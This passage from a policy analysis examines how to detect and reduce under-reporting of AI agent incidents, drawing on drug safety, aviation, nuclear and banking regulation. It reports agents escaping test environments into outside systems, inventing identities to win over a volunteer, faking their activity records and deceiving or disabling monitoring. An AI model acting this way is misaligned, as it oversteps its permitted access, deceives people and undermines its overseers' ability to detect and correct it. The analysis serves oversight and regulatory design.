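Random sampling is inefficient when some alerts are much more suspicious than others. An auditor could instead read every alert in which an agent reached an outside system and randomly sample the rest. The auditor should draw the sample, because a developer could leave out alerts that point to unreported incidents.

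For each reportable event that went unreported, an auditor can check whether staff had called it reportable at the time. This shows whether the company withheld a report or staff misjudged the event. The method misses incidents that raised no alert. An auditor could look for those by sampling raw logs, but reportable events may be so rare that finding none in thousands of logs would prove little. If the logs have been deleted, the auditor has only the note staff wrote when they closed the alert, and can check only whether their reasoning sounds plausible.

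The results also depend on the auditor's judgement. Two researchers in the Microsoft study separately labelled the causes of incidents and, after several rounds, reached near-perfect agreement. Auditors would probably agree less often about whether a deceptive model showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", so two of them should read at least some of the same alerts.

### Lessons from drug safety

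Drug safety researchers have been measuring under-reporting for decades. Regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reports, which doctors and others send in when they suspect a side effect. Researchers find out how many reports are missing by comparing them with the side effects found by closely monitoring hospitals or general practices.

Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median share of unreported reactions was 94%, according to *Why are there deadly drugs?*. The middle half of the review's 43 estimates ran from 82% to 98%, according to *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes under-reporting "as high as 94%", which understates the finding, because half of the estimates were at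 least that high.

Severe reactions can also go unreported to the regulator. The same article on hospital settings cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, staff had submitted reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Severity alone does not seem to explain the difference.

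These studies start from reactions that somebody has found, so they mainly measure whether doctors recognise a reaction as drug-related and report it. They leave out reactions that even close monitoring misses, so the true reporting rate may be even lower.

It would be a mistake to apply the 94% figure to AI, because a busy doctor who reports voluntarily is in a very different position from a frontier developer with lawyers and a legal duty to report. The range is also too wide to give a useful multiplier. The authority would multiply its count by about 6 if 82% of events go unreported, and by 50 if 98% do.

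*Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared spontaneous reports per 10,000 standard daily doses sold with reactions found in an active surveillance study per 10,000 doses used. Dividing by doses makes a small, closely watched group comparable with everyone who takes the drug.

An AI developer could estimate its reporting rate by comparing the number of reports filed per agent hour with the number of reportable events that reviewers find per agent hour. For example, if reviewers read everything that agents did in 10,000 hours and found two reportable events, while the developer filed 0.5 reports per 10,000 hours, the estimated reporting rate would be 25%. But with only two events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 100%, so the reviewers would need a much larger sample.

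AISI's test is one of the few AI records from which an incident rate can be calculated. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. A developer that ran 1,000 similar tests and noticed no such action would have good reason to doubt its monitoring. The comparison works only for similar tests, because results varied by model and AISI had deliberately switched off some safeguards. An Anthropic model took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in 43 runs, and an OpenAI model took the other 2 in 35 runs.

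### Clues in the timing of reports

If a deadline affects how companies behave, reports should bunch just before it. Suppose a law allows 15 days and, judging by the reports that arrive before day 11 and after day 20, about ten a day would normally arrive in between. The authority instead receives 75 in days 11 to 15 and 10 in days 16 to 20, which is 25 more than expected before the deadline and 40 fewer after it.

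The deadline probably led companies to file 25 reports sooner. They may have abandoned the other 15, filed them much later or given a false discovery date to make them appear on time. Bunching can therefore suggest that some reports were never filed, but an inspector would have to check the companies' records to confirm it.

The test needs hundreds of reports, and California may receive only a handful. It also needs the date the developer discovered the incident, which is when the 15-day reporting period starts. California's reporting channel must ask for the date of the incident but isn't required to ask for the date of discovery, so the state may be unable to tell how much of the 15 days a developer used. Adding a field to the form would easily fix this.

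A cluster of incidents just below a severity threshold would suggest that companies understate their figures. For European banks, one criterion for a major incident is that it affects more than 100,000 clients. If banks recorded far more incidents affecting 95,000 to 100,000 clients than 100,000 to 105,000, a regulator would have reason to examine how they had counted. The regulator would need the banks' internal records to make this comparison, because banks don't report most of the smaller incidents.

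This test is hard to apply to the Californian law because its threshold is usually whether anyone died or was injured, which isn't a scale along which events can cluster. The limits of 50 deaths and $1 billion are numerical, but hopefully there will never be enough events near them to plot.

Recent counts also look low because some reports have yet to arrive. Analysts can correct for this if they know what share of reports usually arrives within a given time. For medical devices, 84% of reports with usable dates reached the FDA within 30 days of the manufacturer learning of the event. If the same pattern held today, 840 reports after 30 days would mean about 1,000 eventually. Analysts have to calculate such percentages from older cases, because only the quick reports on recent ones have arrived.

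This correction could matter a great deal for 2026. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI has said that its review of agent logs will take months and that it has been notifying dozens of outside organisations. The number of known incidents from that year will probably keep rising through 2027, even if agents have stopped misbehaving. But the correction adds only reports that will eventually arrive, so it misses incidents at companies that never file.

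### Near misses as a yardstick

In 1931 the American safety engineer Herbert Heinrich claimed that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. If a fixed ratio like this held for AI, it would provide an easy way to check for under-reporting. A developer that disclosed one serious injury and only 20 harmless incidents would seem to be missing about 280 harmless ones.

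The 2026 incidents are too few to confirm any such ratio, or even to distinguish between two ratios that differ by a factor of ten. California's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI had more than 80 loss-of-control incidents, and none is known to have injured anyone. If one incident in 300 caused a major injury, the chance of seeing none in 80 would be about 77%. If one in 30 did, the chance would still be about 7%.

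A longer record might not help much, because there may be no stable ratio. An agent that takes a forbidden route to public statistics will rarely hurt anyone, however often it does so, while one successful attempt to help with a biological weapon could kill thousands. The outcome can also depend on people outside the developer's control. In AISI's test, a volunteer refused malicious code, and another member of the public ran it only in an isolated environment.

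Better monitoring would also change the ratio. A developer that doubled its detection of harmless escapes would seem to have twice as many near misses for each injury, although its agents behaved as before. No near-miss reporting system for AI is in wide use, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, so there is no common baseline count.

Near misses are more useful for following one developer over time. If the number reported per 10,000 agent hours suddenly halves while the models, tasks and monitors stay the same, staff may have stopped recording some of them. The drop would justify an audit, but it would not show how many reports were missing.

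### What California's totals could show

California's first annual summary, due from 1 January 2027, will contain anonymised totals. It could show that developers have used the reporting channel and, if the state breaks the figures down, which types of incident they reported. But if there are only a few reports, a breakdown by type might reveal who filed them, so the state may publish less.

A total of zero reports could mean that no critical safety incident occurred, that developers detected none, that they misclassified the ones they detected or that they withheld reports. Zero would be quite likely even if every developer complied, since most of the known cases from 2026 probably fell outside the definition of a critical safety incident. A higher total the following year could mean more incidents, better monitoring or a wider definition.

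Comparing states' lists would be misleading in a different way. If developers sent the same 40 reports to California, New York and Illinois, any two lists would overlap completely, and capture-recapture would estimate a total of exactly 40, no matter how many other events the developers had kept from all three states.

California already has part of what a better comparison needs, because members of the public can report incidents too. The Office of Emergency Services could publish three numbers without naming anyone: how many qualifying incidents developers reported, how many the public reported, and how many both reported. It would have to read the public's reports first, which the law permits but does not require. The public will mostly know about publicised cases, so an estimate of all incidents based on these numbers would probably be too low. It would also leave out deception inside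 a developer's own systems, unless an employee reported it.

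## Ways to reduce under-reporting

An authority can recover some missing reports without knowing exactly how many there are, but it has to know at what stage they are lost. Immunity for companies that file doesn't help if nobody at the company noticed the incident, and better monitoring achieves little if staff wrongly decide that the incident doesn't count. Regulators in other industries have tried most of the remedies below, but none of these remedies has a track record with frontier developers.

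### Short first notices that a company can withdraw

Staged reporting mainly reduces classification losses, because a company that is unsure whether an event meets the threshold can send a few lines now and decide later. It can also reduce filing losses, since a few lines take less work than a full report.

Two EU laws and the US rules for nuclear reactors require incidents to be reported in stages. The EU laws are NIS2, a cybersecurity directive for essential services such as energy and transport, and DORA, which covers financial firms.

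| | NIS2 | DORA | US nuclear reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notice | 24 hours | 4 hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and within 24 hours of awareness | 1, 4 or 8 hours |
| Clock start | Awareness of a significant incident | Classification and awareness | Usually the event itself |
| Next report | 72 hours after awareness | 72 hours after the first notice | Immediate updates while the event lasts |
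| Final report | One month after the 72-hour report | One month after the latest interim report | 60 days after discovery |
| Withdrawal | No set procedure | The firm can reclassify the incident as not major | At any time, with reasons |

Companies need to include very little in NIS2's 24-hour notice. According to the directive's recitals (*NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110*), a company should indicate whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident is likely to affect other countries. It can also use the notice to ask for help. Under the recitals, governments should make sure that reporting does not take staff away from handling the incident. If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the company sends a progress report instead.

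DORA's 24-hour limit doesn't prevent a slow classification from postponing the deadline for the first notice. A bank that takes three days to classify an incident as major has four hours from then to send the notice.

The nuclear rules set stricter deadlines and are more forgiving of mistakes. eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, the US government's online text of the rule, allows one hour after an operator declares an emergency, four hours for a shutdown required by the plant's safety limits, and eight hours for serious damage to its safety barriers. While the event lasts, the operator must immediately report any worsening and any plant behaviour it does not understand. A similar clause would suit AI agents, because their developers often see what an agent did before they can explain it.

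If the operator later finds that the event was not reportable, it calls the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to withdraw the notice and explain why. The operator can do this at any time, and the NRC keeps the notice and the withdrawal together on file. Operators can also send a voluntary notice and change it to a mandatory one if the event proves reportable.

A short notice makes it worthwhile to report events that probably don't qualify. In the earlier model, a full report cost $60,000, and a developer filed only if it thought the event at least 30% likely to be reportable. If a three-line notice costs $10,000, that threshold falls to 5%:

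0.05 × 0.2 × $1 million = $10,000

A developer that put the chance of an event being reportable at 20% after three days would now send notices about all 1,700 events in the model, including the 340 reportable ones it would otherwise have missed. By day 15 it would know enough to withdraw 1,400 notices and follow the other 300 with full reports. About 70 of the withdrawn notices would still concern reportable events, so the authority should keep withdrawn notices, as the NRC does, and check a sample. The drawback is that 1,360 of the original notices would concern events that were not reportable.

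Withdrawn notices can also show a regulator where its definitions are unclear. *Event Report Guidelines* (LaFlamme, 2024) rewrote the NRC's guidance on degraded plant conditions after the agency analysed which notices operators had submitted and which they had withdrawn.

Two details of the nuclear rules would make it harder for companies to delay the start of the reporting period. For the 60-day report, the period generally starts when a technician first sees the problem, even if an engineer reviews it much later. Operators also have two working days to report any other information they have identified as significant for public safety. According to the NRC, a company "cannot evade the rule by never 'finding' information to be significant", because its efforts to evaluate the information can show that it considered the information significant. A similar clause in an AI law would make it risky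 for a company to keep an incident under investigation for weeks without classifying it.

Reporting on short deadlines is a burden, and the NRC has tried to reduce it. Its *Reporting requirements for nuclear power reactors and independent spent fuel storage installations* (2000) extended some deadlines to match when the agency needed the information. Critics later asked it to go further. In a petition that the NRC opened for comment in 2018, they argued that many telephone notices duplicate what operators already tell the inspectors stationed at their plants. NRC staff have since proposed dropping some non-emergency notices. Frontier developers have no equivalent inspectors under the state laws, so their notices are less likely to be redundant.

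Staged reporting fails if the later stages never come, which the three state laws allow because they make amended reports optional.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour reduces under-reporting by making it less risky for a company or person to file a report. The best-known example is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and hazards in confidence.

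The system followed a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington Dulles descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before passing reports on, except in those about accidents and crimes. The FAA's rules bar it from using the other reports for enforcement.

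A pilot who breaks an FAA rule can also avoid a fine or suspension by meeting four conditions:

- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when the pilot learned or should have learned of it.
- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found that the pilot committed another violation in the previous five years.

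A pilot who reports a violation within 10 days can avoid a penalty, although the FAA can still record that the pilot broke the rule. A pilot who misses the deadline loses this protection but commits no new offence, so pilots have a reason to report promptly and late reporters have no extra reason to hide. The deadline also discourages pilots from waiting to see whether the FAA has noticed before they decide to report.

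The move to NASA is reasonable evidence that it matters who receives the reports, although nobody ran a controlled comparison of the two arrangements. Unlike NASA, the Illinois Attorney General both receives developers' reports and sues for penalties. California assigns the two roles to separate offices, but officials can share the reports.

GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports from frontier developers. Such protection could matter in Illinois, where, according to the National Law Review, a large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own published safety framework. If the framework promises to keep test agents off the internet, a developer that reports an agent's escape comes close to admitting that it broke the framework.

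Anonymity would be harder to copy from aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar routes, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories. Their employees could probably guess which laboratory an anonymised report described.

Critics can object that a safe harbour protects negligence. A developer might run agents in a test environment it knows is leaky, report the break-in two days later and pay nothing. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, therefore wants liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbour. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme.

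These positions are compatible if the protection covers the report and not the incident. The state could agree not to use a prompt report as evidence for a penalty, while people harmed by the agent could still sue and investigators could still prove negligence from the logs. The aviation system also shows how to exclude careless behaviour. In *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982), a case about pilots who landed at the wrong airport, a US appeals court said that someone who turns suddenly and knocks over a cup of coffee has acted inadvertently, but someone who spills it after setting it on the very edge of a table has made a choice.

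By that standard, a developer that knowingly used a leaky test environment would get no protection. But companies choose nearly everything about how they test their models, so if a court applied the standard strictly, the safe harbour might cover almost nothing. A pilot with a fixed end date would show whether developers trusted the protection enough to report more. With only about five companies taking part, though, only a large change could be distinguished from chance.

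### Quarterly summaries for minor events

A rule can let companies report minor events in batches, which reduces classification losses if staff are reluctant to start a formal process over something small. Batch reporting has gone badly wrong in US medical device regulation.

From the late 1990s until 2019, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of injuries and malfunctions with well-known causes, instead of a separate report on each. The FDA still wanted individual reports of deaths. It left the summaries out of its public database of device problems. In 2019 the journalist Christina Jewett revealed that in 2016 the public database had received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions from surgical staplers, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports had gone into the summaries. A surgeon who checked the database would have seen less than 1% of the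 total. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and published about 5.7 million of the old reports.

The FDA had allowed the manufacturers to report this way, so stricter enforcement would not have helped. The information reached the FDA but not the public. Incident reports under the state AI laws are already confidential, so the same would quite likely happen with any summary tier that California adds.

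Summaries can also hide a pattern from the authority. A developer might list 400 blocked attempts by agents to leave their test environments without mentioning that 350 of them used the same flaw. Developers should therefore group events by cause and by the outside system involved, and file an individual report when the number of events rises unusually. The state should publish the totals. Developers would not need a new filing procedure, because SB 53, as reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack, already provides a confidential channel for large developers' summaries of risks from internal use.

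Regulators could also require companies to record minor events internally instead of reporting them. A US rule on cybersecurity at nuclear plants, published by FindLaw, requires operators to use their repair-tracking system to log vulnerabilities and failures within 24 hours. This spares the regulator thousands of entries, but it works only if inspectors read the logs.

### Keeping logs and tracing agents

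GovAI also wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. Preserved logs reduce under-reporting caused by misclassification, because staff can correct an early misjudgement only if the evidence still exists. The logs also help auditors and investigators find events that everyone missed at the time.

The 2026 incidents give a rough idea of how long developers should keep logs. At least 44 days passed before OpenAI learned that its agents had entered the Australian Medicare portal, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no logs of the entry left to examine. Keeping logs for six months would have been enough in that case, and keeping them for a year would also cover the agent activity from March that outside researchers uncovered in the autumn.

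Keeping logs for a long time creates a privacy problem when they contain users' conversations. But many of the 2026 incidents began in tests or training, where an agent's actions involve few or no users. A law could set a retention period of one year for test and training logs and a shorter one for conversations, and require deletion to stop as soon as an alert looks serious. The logs would also need protection from the agents, since some agents at Hugging Face faked parts of their activity records.

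Agent attribution means establishing which developer's agent took an action. It lets a victim who sees an intrusion alert that developer, which reduces the number of incidents that go unreported because the developer missed them. GovAI recommends requiring more reliable attribution, which could have shortened the four days OpenAI took to link the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

Developers could help reduce under-reporting by routing all their agents' internet traffic through addresses registered to them and keeping a record of every connection. A victim could then look up the address and call the company. Asking agents to identify themselves would be less reliable. In the UK government's July test, agents invented identities to win over a software volunteer. Registered addresses would not help a victim trace an agent that reached the internet by an unregistered route, or a model that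 an unknown operator was running on its own computers.

### Reports from victims, evaluators and employees

When several groups can report incidents, one group may report what another misses or hides. Wei and Heim describe a study of an emergency department in which medical staff identified most new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers found others. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. Reports of pesticide poisoning come from farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres, among others.

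A simple improvement would be to require the state offices to read the reports they receive from the public. The offices could also forward each credible report to the developer and start the reporting clock then, so that poor monitoring would no longer postpone the deadline indefinitely. A law could also require outside evaluators to report what they see in tests, which SB 53 does not do.

Outsiders will also send mistaken and malicious reports, and several people may describe the same break-in. A short form with fields for times, network addresses and log extracts would filter out some of these reports, but it might also discourage victims who lack the technical skill to complete it.

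Employees can reveal incidents that have no outside witness, including deception inside the company's network, and can reveal that managers knew an event was reportable and kept quiet. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists whistleblower protection among the main parts of SB 53, alongside incident reporting and published safety frameworks. Illinois bans retaliation against covered employees and requires large developers to set up anonymous internal reporting channels.

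The whistleblower protections in both the California and Illinois laws have gaps. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Illinois protects reports of violations of its AI law and of conduct that creates a substantial public safety risk from a catastrophic AI risk. An agent's harmless break-in may be neither, so an employee who reported one might have to rely on other whistleblower laws. A wider definition of a reportable incident would therefore protect more employees and produce more reports.

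Even good legal protection may not be enough in a small team. If only four people saw the logs, the sender of an anonymous message about them may be easy to identify.

### Audits and independent investigations

From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts of interest. The audit must assess the developer's internal controls and whether the developer substantially complies with the law. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version and send both to the state.

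Audits can find incidents that a company misclassified or failed to report, provided the auditor samples closed alerts as well as the incidents the company labelled reportable. The Illinois audit checks compliance with the law, so it may not reveal harmless break-ins that the law doesn't cover.

Auditors' independence is another weak point because developers choose and pay them. The Institute for Security and Technology discusses this problem in a proposal for testing models before release, which assumes a new industry of private assessors. It suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent because there are so few laboratories.

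GovAI proposes adding independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. An investigation starts with one event and can work backwards to earlier ones with the same cause. The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack could not do this fully, because OpenAI let them examine only an 18-day period. Investigators who could choose the period might also find incidents the company had overlooked or failed to report.

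GovAI wants developers to plan how they will fix the failures, authorities to check that they do so, and other developers to hear the lessons. These steps could reduce under-reporting indirectly, since engineers may be more willing to write reports if they see that reports lead to changes.

### Penalties for late and missing reports

A company that has missed the deadline should still be better off filing than staying silent. In the earlier model, a developer that was 90% sure on day 15 faced an expected penalty of $180,000 for not filing. Filing cost it $60,000 plus any late penalty.

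The Illinois law already has a suitable penalty for lateness, but uses it for something else. A large developer that operates in the state without filing the required registration details can be charged $1,000 a day. At that rate, an incident report 12 days late would cost $12,000, and filing would remain much cheaper than silence. At $10,000 a day, silence would become cheaper once the report was 14 days late:

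$60,000 + 0.9 × $140,000 = $186,000

Steep daily fines can therefore backfire unless the penalty for concealment is much larger. The state could reserve the maximum penalty for companies that withhold reports they know are due, falsify dates or delete evidence. To distinguish these companies from those that are only slow, it would need a record of who knew what and when, which is another reason to preserve logs.

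Some companies might choose to pay a modest late fee rather than report on time. The state could charge the lower rate only to developers that file before anyone else reveals the incident, and raise the fee for repeated lateness. In the medical device data, three manufacturers accounted for more than half of all late reports, which supports a focus on repeat offenders.

IAPS suggests a bond-like financial incentive for voluntary schemes. Developers would pay money in advance and get it back in instalments as long as they took part in good faith. The threat of losing an instalment might be more credible than the threat of a lawsuit, but the sum would have to be large to matter to a company with billions in revenue, and somebody would have to judge whether developers were acting in good faith.

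### The office that receives the reports

Better reporting rules can overload the authority that receives the reports. The Frontier Model Forum recommends developing the capacity to respond alongside the duty to report, with staff and procedures to match the number and severity of incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a related point about a proposal that would let a developer release its model if CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, missed the deadline for evaluating it. The evaluation requirement would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to meet its deadlines.

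Nuclear operators call an NRC duty officer whose job is to take their reports. The NRC says the vast majority of reports do not require it to activate its incident response programme. A regulator that wants early notice has to accept reports that turn out to be harmless. If it treats them as a waste of time, companies will learn to wait before reporting.

NIS2 also sets a deadline for the authority. Hannes Snellman's *Cybersecurity risk-management measures and reporting obligations* reproduces the clause, under which the authority should respond to an early warning within 24 hours where possible, with initial feedback and, on request, guidance. Useful advice within a day gives a company a reason to report besides fear of a fine. According to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, information is also shared more widely, through anonymised national summaries every three months and findings every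 six months. California's summary will be much less frequent, at once a year.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, lists the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks. One contributor to the report now works at the state's Office of Emergency Services, so the office has at least begun to gain expertise.

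### An illustrative three-tier schedule

The schedule below combines these remedies. It covers training, evaluation and internal use, as GovAI recommends. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) classes frontier AI as a "security-critical" sector, like nuclear power and aviation, but its legally mandated regime would begin only after deployment. That limit could exclude the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test.

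| | Emergency | Breakout | Minor event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Death or serious injury, or immediate danger of either; a model that the developer cannot stop; stolen weights that it has not contained | An agent's unauthorised entry into an outside system; deception or disabling of monitoring; any other removal of weights from the developer's control | Blocked attempts to escape; brief monitoring failures with no sign of deception |
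| Clock start | Reason to suspect the event | Facts that support a reasonable belief, or a credible outside report | End of the quarter |
| First notice | By telephone as soon as possible, and within 24 hours | Short form within 72 hours | Totals by cause within 15 days |
| Follow-up | Updates when the danger changes; full report within 30 days; independent investigation | Report on the cause and repair within 30 days | Logs kept for a year; random checks |
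| Protection | No penalty for an honest false alarm; no protection from liability for the incident | The state cannot use a prompt report as evidence for a penalty, unless the developer acted deliberately or recklessly | No penalty for events listed honestly |

A developer could withdraw an emergency or breakout notice at any time by giving reasons, and the authority would keep the record.

Suppose the agent in the earlier example, which enters a town's water control system, changes the chemical dosing at 10 p.m. on Monday. The utility notices at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, looks up the network address and calls the developer. By 10 a.m. an engineer has found the connection in the agent's logs. The developer has until 10 a.m. on Wednesday at the latest to telephone the authority, but the call only needs to cover the town, the system and whether the agent is still connected. Officials can then warn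 residents within the hour.

If nobody is ill yet, SB 53 would probably not require even the 24-hour notice, but under the illustrative schedule the danger alone is enough to require notice. The full report is due 30 days after the call. Anyone the water makes ill can still sue, despite the protection. If the logs later show that another company's agent changed the dosing, the developer withdraws its notice and pays nothing.

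In the near miss described at the start, an agent enters an unrelated company's server on Tuesday night, reads a list of documents and leaves. An engineer notices strange traffic on Friday. If by Monday she has found the login, which supports a reasonable belief that the agent entered the server, the short form is due on Thursday. On Wednesday the team becomes sure of what happened, so even the first notice can be fairly complete. If the developer did not know about the route to the internet, the state cannot use the report to penalise the developer for breaking its own framework.

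Now suppose that the engineer is busy on Friday and closes the alert. The server's owner might still report the intrusion, a colleague might use the anonymous channel, or an auditor might pick the alert for review. If each of these has an independent 20% chance of exposing the event, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

The schedule would be expensive to run. Suppose six developers each send two breakout notices a month, or 144 a year in total, and withdraw a third of them. If an analyst needs half a day for each notice and three days for each of the 96 full reports, the work takes 360 days a year, which two full-time analysts could cover. The emergency telephone would cost more, because keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes about five staff working 35 hours each, however few calls come in. At the model's invented costs of $10,000 per notice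 and $60,000 per report, each developer would spend about $1.2 million a year on breakouts alone.

Besides the expense, the state would give up some penalties against careless companies in exchange for information, and victims of a harmless break-in might have no losses to sue over. A year of detailed agent logs would be valuable to a thief. The list of events would need regular revision as agents failed in new ways, and developers could lawfully leave out new failures until the list was revised. The schedule would also leave most of the detection problem unsolved. If an agent deceives its developer inside the company's own network and triggers no alert, there is no victim to call, no closed alert to audit and nothing for an employee to report.
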